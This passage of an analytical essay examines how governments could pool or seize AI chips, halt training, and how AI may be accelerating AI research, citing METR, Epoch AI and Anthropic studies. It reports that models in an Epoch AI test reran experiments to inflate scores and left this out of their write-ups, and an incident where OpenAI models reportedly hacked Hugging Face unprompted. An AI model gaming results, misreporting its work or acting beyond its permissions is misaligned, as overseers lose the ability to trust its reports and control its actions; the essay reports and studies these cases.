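| 2027 (banks' forecast) | $1 trillion | 24% | 5 months |

In 2024 an Apollo-sized program would have nearly doubled spending. By 2026 it would be a much smaller shock. The four companies already plan to spend about 2.4 percent of the GDP figure used in Berg and Ho's estimate, which is three times Apollo's share of GDP. The roughly 75 percent of that spending that goes to AI is still more than twice Apollo's share. To double private capex, a government would have to pay for the equivalent of three Apollo programs at once.

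Even the six months in the table is a generous estimate, because memory makers have sold out their supply and much of the extra money would go on higher prices in the first year.

The comparison with the atomic bomb fails on this point. In 1942 no private industry was spending billions on enriching uranium, so almost everything the government bought added to total investment. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues more generally that nuclear analogies are misguiding AI policy.

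### Taking over private computing power

A state can combine rival companies' chips and decide what they are used for, neither of which is possible with money alone. Berg and Ho estimate that combining chips would by itself multiply the compute behind the largest project by four or five, putting it about a year ahead of trend. Pooling the five leading developers' chips would give a slightly smaller gain of 3.5 times, but a government could take other companies' chips too. The five hyperscalers own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, 6.5 times OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. If the same proportion of the pool went into the largest training run, it would be 6.5 times as large and 1.2 years ahead of trend.

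The second power matters more. If about 42 million H100-equivalents are now running worldwide, the hyperscalers own around 30 million of them, though some are outside the United States. At the speeds Berg and Ho assume, those chips could do 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The training run that Berg and Ho expected from a three-year national project could therefore be done today without new chips. But the government would have to stop nearly everything else those chips do during that time, including running chatbots, cloud services and the systems that choose advertisements.

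Few governments would take over privately owned computing power outside a war. Doing so could also damage the investment that produced the chips, because shareholders and lenders might stop paying for data centers if the state could take the computing power whenever it became valuable. Suppose a takeover gives the project 4.5 times as much computing power as the largest developer had. If the project's computing power then grows only 1.6-fold a year, while the developer's would have grown 2.6-fold without the takeover, the lead is gone after about three years. To prevent this, the government would have to compensate the owners well or pay for new chips itself.

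Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to seize the AI companies for a quite different reason, namely that their owners hold a dangerous technology. A government that nationalized them for that reason might well train smaller models.

### Emergency powers

The main legal tool in the United States is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to fill national security orders before commercial ones. Presidents have used it to get ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic, fire hoses in 2021 and baby formula in 2022, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. In January 2024, the Biden administration used it to make AI developers report their safety tests, as Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*,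 but officials have not used it to obtain chips for AI.

The act came up again in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job. The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had considered using it to pressure Nvidia's board into reinstating him. The act doesn't let a president choose a company's managers, but one official told the newspaper that it could force Nvidia to move production to military projects. The Pentagon said these discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Even if the denial is accurate, the official's description shows how a government could redirect chips quickly without a new law.

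It is uncertain how far the Defense Production Act could go. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, thinks the act seems meant to allow fairly heavy-handed control of the economy. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize industries they favor. Both readings suggest that the law's wording would do little to stop a president who wanted chips, although the companies could still fight an order in court.

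A priority order could change who gets chips, though it would not increase the total. The number running worldwide probably rose by about 26 million H100-equivalents in 2026. With half of those, a project could have completed a training run of 9×10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, finishing in the spring of 2027. If the largest training run keeps growing 4.5-fold a year from Grok 4, it will reach that size around the end of 2028, more than a year and a half later. Other buyers would have kept the chips they already owned but received only half as many new ones.

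### War and trial runs

Berg and Ho point out that the government might start such a project because of a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of new chips. In mid-2025, losing that supply would have ruined the plan. They valued the AI hardware then in the United States at $99 billion, which at their prices is about 2.2 million H100s, or 8 percent of what the project needed. The existing stock is now large enough for one enormous training run even if deliveries stop. But a war would prevent a second run, because the project could not replace worn-out chips or buy better ones.

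The time needed for smaller trial runs is a problem in peacetime too. Berg and Ho suspect that such runs are partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected. Suppose a government took over the hyperscalers' chips in January 2027 and immediately began a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP. It would finish in April 2027, 2.2 years ahead of the trend from Grok 4. If the project first did a run ten times the size of Grok 4's and then one ten times larger again, with three months between runs to study the results, the final run would finish in April 2028, 1.2 years ahead of the trend.

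This schedule also allows no time for the government to organize the project. Officials would have to negotiate with the companies, settle lawsuits and get competing research teams to share their methods, and each month spent on this would shorten the lead by a month.

### Could a government do it in secret?

A government would struggle to hide a megaproject that needed new data centers. Epoch AI tracks the Stargate sites with satellite images and regulatory filings, and can see when an individual building gets its roof. The chips would also show up in suppliers' sales, and an order large enough to matter would leave other customers short of chips.

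Training a very large model in existing data centers would be much easier to conceal. Companies already do large training runs without announcing them, so a government that borrowed one developer's research chips for four months might attract no attention. Forecasters would miss the jump in training compute, and rival developers and investors would not react to the resulting model until news of it leaked. Secrecy would therefore delay the effect of new capabilities on spending and could make the eventual reaction more abrupt. Governments already keep some of what they know about AI from investors. For example, the House committee's report on Chinese models has a classified annex.

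### A sudden stop

A state can also cut the inputs to AI, possibly in response to what AI has done. A bipartisan bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own, without anyone intending it. Investors might have seen the same incident as proof of how capable the models had become.

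Most of the restrictions so far have been on construction. Texas stopped approving permits for gas plants at data centers for two months in the autumn of 2026, then approved about 5 gigawatts in one week of November. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised during the campaign to pause all data center permits until new rules were in place. Three of Stargate's seven sites, with almost half of its planned capacity, are in Texas. After the November elections, OpenAI discussed lowering its expectations for computing capacity in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

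A pause in permits takes effect slowly. Sites that already have permits can continue, and companies can move new projects to other states, as OpenAI did when it dropped an expansion at Abilene in favor of other locations. A two-month pause in one state therefore has little effect on the world's stock of chips. A national pause that kept new chips from coming into use for a year would put that stock a year behind its trend, where it would stay unless growth later sped up.

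An order to stop training would cut the computing power going into large runs to zero on the day it took effect, which no market crash could do.

However, a training ban that left chip production alone would be easy to reverse. If it lasted a year and the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, developers would then have the hardware for a run of the size the old trend predicted, 4.5 times the previous record, or well beyond it. The first large run would be riskier because developers would lack some of the experience they would have gained from intermediate runs. To avoid a jump when the ban ended, the government would have to limit the growth of the chip stock too, or let the size of training runs rise in stages.

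## AI research labour as a new input

A ban on large training runs would still leave developers free to use their chips for running AI systems that do AI research. Such systems write code, run experiments and look for better algorithms. Human researchers are slow to hire, and staff at the leading developers has grown only about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT came out. AI research labour can grow much faster, because it is the product of three things that a developer can change quickly:

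AI research labour = chips running it × work done per chip × quality of the work

The number of chips devoted to a task can jump when a company reallocates them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). That share must have started below 1 percent, so it may already be too large to grow 100-fold again.

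Quality can jump when a developer loads a better model onto chips it already has, without waiting for new factories, buildings or power. Cunningham and colleagues use older research on the trade-off between training models and running them to estimate roughly how many extra chips a better model is worth. Each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index is worth 16 to 35 percent more chips. A five-point improvement, about four months of progress at the recent pace, would be worth 2.1 to 4.5 times as many chips. By comparison, the world's stock of AI chips takes a year to grow 2.6-fold. The estimate could be well off because it combines two studies of different tasks and models.

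### How fast the input could grow

Falling prices give another estimate. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. On average, the cost of a given score fell 13-fold a year.

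If a developer's spending on AI research labour grows 1.7-fold a year, the recent pace of hyperscaler capex, the amount of constant-quality work it can buy grows by

13 × 1.7 ≈ 22-fold a year

The world's stock of AI chips would take more than three years to grow that much. Spending could also rise faster than 1.7-fold. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. At these rates, the result would be 39-fold for OpenAI and 52-fold for Anthropic.

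But the 13-fold figure is one of the higher estimates. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence: A Quality-Adjusted Price Index for AI Services*, found that quality-adjusted prices only halved each year, and that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use so much more text per task.

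| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Growth in work bought if spending grows 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores | 75× | 128× |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13× | 22× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10× | 9–17× |
| Roodman and Bye, scores reached two years earlier | 4.7× | 8× |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1× | 3.5× |
| Zhu, per completed task | none | 1.7× |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which prices each analyst tracks. Zhu's index covers the posted prices of 3,208 models, while Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model that reaches each score. A developer can choose the cheapest suitable model for its own research, which is a reason to use the higher figures. But Roodman and Bye suggest that prices fall fastest at first because companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. A developer never pays that premium on its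 own models, so it doesn't benefit when the premium disappears. Benchmark questions are also much neater than research, where someone has to check the work and often have it redone.

Part of the price fall comes from better chips. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses an estimate that excludes chip improvements and puts the remaining fall at 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. AI research labour would grow at roughly that rate if a developer added no hardware and did not improve the quality of the work.

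Research may need better work more than it needs additional work of the same quality. Tadepalli points out that in the usual economic models of research, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That seems wrong, and equally so for copies of a mediocre AI. Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they all ran on cheap models, but most of them would be of little use for designing the next frontier model.

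### How research could speed itself up

Economists usually describe research with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's work in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI algorithms, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. R is research input, the combined effort of people and AI. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.5, doubling the research input speeds up progress by only 41 percent. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates, and δ is a constant.

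Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same while A rises, so growth slows. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with every advance if λ is greater than β.

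The returns parameter r, equal to λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research input to date doubles. If r is above 1, a doubling of research input more than doubles efficiency, which supplies more than enough AI labour for the next doubling. Progress then accelerates without added hardware, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, each improvement adds less AI labour than the next one requires, and progress slows.

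Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and researchers working in parallel don't duplicate each other's work. With r at 2, the second doubling takes 8.5 months, the third 6 and the fifth 3. With r at 0.8, the second takes 14 months, the third 17 and the fifth 24.

With r at 2, the equation also implies infinite efficiency after 41 months, so r must fall eventually. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why it might fall early. First, some improvements are limited in size. A program that already uses half of a chip's potential, for example, can become at most twice as fast. Second, if AI speeds up one part of training but not another, the slow part soon accounts for nearly all of the cost. An r above 1 today could therefore produce rapid growth that ends after a few doublings.

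### Why estimates of r disagree

If efficiency and research input have both grown steadily for some time, r is the ratio of their growth rates:

r = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / ln(yearly growth factor of research input)

In Tadepalli's central case, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and research staff 2.4-fold, so r is 1.07. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple, which gives an r of exactly 1.

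Several other estimates come from researchers at Epoch AI and the nonprofit Forethought. They include those in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The oldest estimate in the table is from *Estimating idea production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024).

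| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
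| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are close to the value at which the prediction changes from slowdown to acceleration, and most of the ranges include that value. Ho and Whitfill blame flawed data and models for the disagreement, and want experiments to settle it.

Efficiency growth is the hardest part to measure. One estimate, based on how much training compute language models needed from 2012 to 2023, is 2.7-fold a year. With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, that gives an r of about 1.15. Anson Ho's 2026 estimate for the whole process of making a model is tenfold a year, which gives an r of 2.7. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) retrained older kinds of model with and without later inventions. It attributes a gain of almost 7,000-fold over eleven years to these inventions, but nearly all of it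 appears only in very large training runs. The part that helps at any scale is 2.6-fold, or 9 percent a year, which would give an r of 0.1.

Research input is also uncertain, because most estimates count employees, but developers also spend heavily on computing for experiments and, lately, on AI research labour. If total input has grown faster than staff, r is lower than these estimates suggest. The dates don't match well either, since Tadepalli compares staff growth since late 2022 with price data from April 2024 to November 2025.

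### Whether experiments need too much computing power

Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would need computing power to test their ideas. If more thinking can't replace experiments, adding AI researchers will soon contribute little without more computing power.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. A common formula, with equal weights for both inputs, is

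R = [½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is the computing power available for experiments and L is labour, each relative to its starting level. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows what happens to research input if computing power stays fixed and labour grows.

| Elasticity | Labour up 100-fold | Labour up 10,000-fold | Highest possible gain |
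|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 0.5 | 1.98× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 5.3× | 11× | 16× |
| 1 | 10× | 100× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35× | 3,200× | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour doesn't quite double research input, and going past double requires more chips. Any elasticity below 1 implies such a ceiling, though at 0.8 it is high enough to allow a very large acceleration first.

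The elasticity also changes the value of r that a software intelligence explosion requires. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if the elasticity is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the usual condition. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, their condition implies that r has to exceed 2, because labour then contributes only half of any growth in research input. None of the central estimates in the earlier table is that high. If the elasticity is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find over time, in which case human researchers alone would eventually produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

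Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity. They collected wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers in that time. Companies shifted heavily toward computing, as they would if the two were good substitutes, which gave an elasticity estimate of 2.58.

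They then changed one assumption, supposing that research depends on the number of experiments nearly as large as the latest model, rather than on the total amount of computing. Each such experiment costs more as models grow, and its price has risen faster than wages. With this change, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

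The second result is weaker than it looks. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training. As they acknowledge, this nearly amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they want to measure. The one-third ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year used about nine times as much computing as its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true ratio was constant, but no one knows whether it was. The first result uses better data but leaves out the growing size of experiments, which is the main reason to worry about a bottleneck.

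In reply to the bottleneck objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI researchers could get more experiments out of the same chips. This reply works if useful experiments can stay the same size, but not if they have to keep pace with the best model, because a better algorithm improves both in the same proportion.

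A more promising way around the bottleneck is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers can predict how an idea will perform from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. Researchers already do this to some extent. For this to prevent a bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at it, so that the tests they need keep shrinking relative to the largest models. Neither of Whitfill and Wu's models includes this possibility.

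Training runs could be a bottleneck too. If most new algorithms help only at large scale, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found, developers need ever larger runs to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which algorithms stop helping once their quality exceeds the training compute available, so capability levels off if the supply of chips is fixed. But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work at large scale because they were looking for ways to improve larger models, and that they would look for other kinds of algorithms if the supply of chips were fixed.

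### Task by task, or all at once

Davidson and Houlden start with an AI that can already do all AI research. In practice AI takes over the work one task at a time, as it does in Davidson's earlier simulation, so AI research labour may arrive much more gradually. Tadepalli works out what AI labour adds when AI can do only some of the tasks.

Suppose a developer has AI labour equal to a thousand times its human staff. The table gives total research input as a multiple of what the staff could do alone. The elasticity measures how easily extra work on one research task makes up for too little work on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's *GATE* model, and considers values from 0 to 0.83 possible.

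| Share of research tasks AI can do | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 1.8× |
| 50% | 2× | 5.8× |
| 90% | 10× | 207× |
| 99% | 100× | 960× |
| 100% | 1,001× | 1,001× |

At an elasticity of 0, every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, so the last 1 percent of tasks, still done by people, limits the rest. When AI learns to do those tasks, research input jumps tenfold. At 0.61, the same step adds only 4 percent, because plentiful work on the other tasks has already made up for most of the shortage. Research input still rises enormously, but most of the rise comes as the share of tasks done by people falls from 50 to 1 percent.

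AI could pass through that stage quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tracks the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. If AI could do half of all research tasks today, four doublings would bring it to almost 99 percent in 17 months. But better software produced less than half of the past progress, and more computing power produced the rest. With a fixed stock of chips, the same change would take about three years.

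The figure of 60 percent comes from only 96 tasks, and Tadepalli's range for the underlying parameter implies anything from 30 to 73 percent. The tests also leave out work that has no clear end, such as deciding what to study next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, but people still set the company's priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. If AI remains poor at making these decisions, the last few percent could take far longer than the trend implies.

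For progress to sustain itself on fixed chips, AI has to take over tasks quickly and need less computing power for each one. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if it only learns new tasks, the same chips have less time for each kind of work. Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations, which drew the uncertain numbers at random from plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The need to reduce computing power per task was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations.

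Cunningham and colleagues test whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do part of the work. Under their assumptions, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capability index. If r is 1, a 4.5-point gain must at least double research input, or progress will slow without more hardware. They estimate that doubling research input has recently taken a gain of about 8 points, even if Anthropic's engineers are right about how much AI speeds up their work. The feedback would therefore have to become almost twice as strong, and they think it has been strengthening.

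Developers' decisions could make AI research labour grow more suddenly than technical progress alone would. Suppose a developer uses 5 percent of its chips for AI research labour and half of them to serve customers. If it decides that research is now worth more than revenue and moves the customers' chips to AI research labour, that labour rises 11-fold with no new hardware and no better model. A developer that had held back from using AI in research, for safety or legal reasons, could make a similar jump by changing its policy. This is the case in which Christiano expects an abrupt takeoff.

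If AI speeds up AI research, outsiders might not notice for some time. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become very good at improving algorithms without getting much better at most paid work, because computers can check improvements to algorithms much more easily. Ho and Whitfill warn that developers might concentrate on automating their own research, so that progress speeds up before most of the world knows.

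## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The claim that AI is speeding up AI research can mean that AI writes much of the code, that people finish particular tasks faster with it, that a company produces more useful research, or that the company's models are improving faster. These can change by very different amounts. The share of code written by AI is easy to measure and has changed the most, while the rate at which models improve matters most for forecasts and is the hardest to measure.

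Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before early 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

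### Why faster coding may barely change the rate of progress

Suppose coding takes up a quarter of a researcher's time, and AI makes it eight times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest of the job. Suppose also that better algorithms depend equally on research labour and on computing power for experiments, so that algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of any speed-up in labour. Finally, suppose that algorithms account for 60 percent of progress in capability, and that growing training compute, which AI doesn't affect here, accounts for the rest.

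| What speeds up | By how much | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8× | |
| The researcher's whole job | 1.28× | 1 / (0.75 + 0.25/8) |
| Progress in algorithms | 1.13× | √1.28 |
| Progress in capability | 1.08× | 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.13 |

AI could therefore write nearly all of the code while models improved only 8 percent faster. Even if coding took no time, models would improve only 9 percent faster.

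But a researcher in this example would finish only 1.28 times as many projects, and so produce 1.28 times as much code, while Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much. Either they now put far more code into each project, or their research output has grown by more than the example allows. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line is as good as before, coding agents must have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, though others at METR disagree.

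Some of the extra code goes into work people would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one kind of error, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Code review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review offset the gains.

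### How much faster people work with AI

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

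In a follow-up METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. By then many developers were unwilling to do some tasks without AI, probably the ones where it helped most, so the follow-up may well understate the benefit.

The models in the first trial are long out of date, but the result still shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

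AI can save a lot of time on a task without adding as much value. If a researcher uses AI to build a chart tool in an hour instead of a 40-hour week, the task goes 40 times as fast, but the tool may be worth only an hour's work. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much time it saved them.

The largest speed-ups come from tasks with a fixed goal and a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and that nobody should expect real training runs to speed up as much.

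### Whether AI can do research on its own

Epoch AI tested two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, on a whole research project, from the first idea to the final result (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on, and cut off its internet access.

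GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. With training time held equal, it achieved only 15 percent, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, effectively no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, even though they had noted in their transcripts that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left them out. People therefore had to check everything, which uses up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

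Newer models had probably seen the paper during training, but they still fell short of the human result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the published method. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a research idea, not just thinking of one. However, Epoch AI has tested only one invention this way, and the models worked without the human guidance that models get at AI companies.

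Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the original authors may have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on these case studies, is right that most benchmarks avoid open-ended research by using narrow tasks with results that are easy to verify.

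Anthropic compared Claude agents with two researchers on the AI safety problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, the researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible performance. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

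Models' judgment also seems to be improving, from a lower level. Anthropic found 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. When the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

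### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the rate of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

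METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that this may not hold for messier real-world work.

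METR guesses AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, is not the cause. Todd considers other explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, including chance and a developer catching up with its rivals. METR also thinks other factors played a part in late 2025.

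Readers cannot check the 80 percent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said this information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI plausibly be the cause.

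In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but still less than twofold. The company was less sure of this in the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

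In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this, but the filing adds no new measurement. METR's measurement has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't show whether the observed rate has passed 2.

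### What a doubling would require

If AI has caused most of a doubling in the rate of progress, it must have made the researchers far more than twice as fast. The table gives rough estimates of their speedup, found by running the earlier example backwards and assuming, as METR does, that AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed.

| Rate of progress in capability | Rate with AI's contribution alone | Speed-up in research labour needed |
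|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.24× | 2× |
| 1.9× | 1.72× | 4.8× |
| 3× | 2.6× | 13× |

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, makes a similar calculation for a full doubling and gets 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about 12 times.

Even the 4.8-fold speed-up would be hard to reach. If AI did part of a researcher's job instantly and left the rest unchanged, that part would have to be 79 percent of the job. Coding alone is very unlikely to make up that much. OpenAI reports that its agents do very little high-level planning, and that humans had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

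These findings and the poor results in Epoch AI's test do not refute METR's estimate. A researcher who directs several agents can work much faster even if the agents would fail alone. Anthropic also argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which suits AI better than inventing a new training method. That may well be true, but a speed-up of five to ten times is so large that METR's central figure could easily be too high.

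### A gradual rise or a sudden break

A year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate would put Anthropic about eleven months ahead of its earlier trend. METR's figure compares the average rates before and after October 2025, so it doesn't show how the rate changed over time. Progress may have jumped to 1.9 times the old rate and stayed there, or it may have sped up steadily over the year from the old rate to 2.8 times that rate. Both give the same average, but progress would now be much faster in the second case.

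The public models alone look more like a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise kept its usual pace. By Anthropic's analysis, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend that rises 13.6 points a year, which put it five months ahead. Opus 4.7, a weaker model that came out later, was only 1 point above the trend. Mowshowitz thinks the newer internal models rule out a single jump. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

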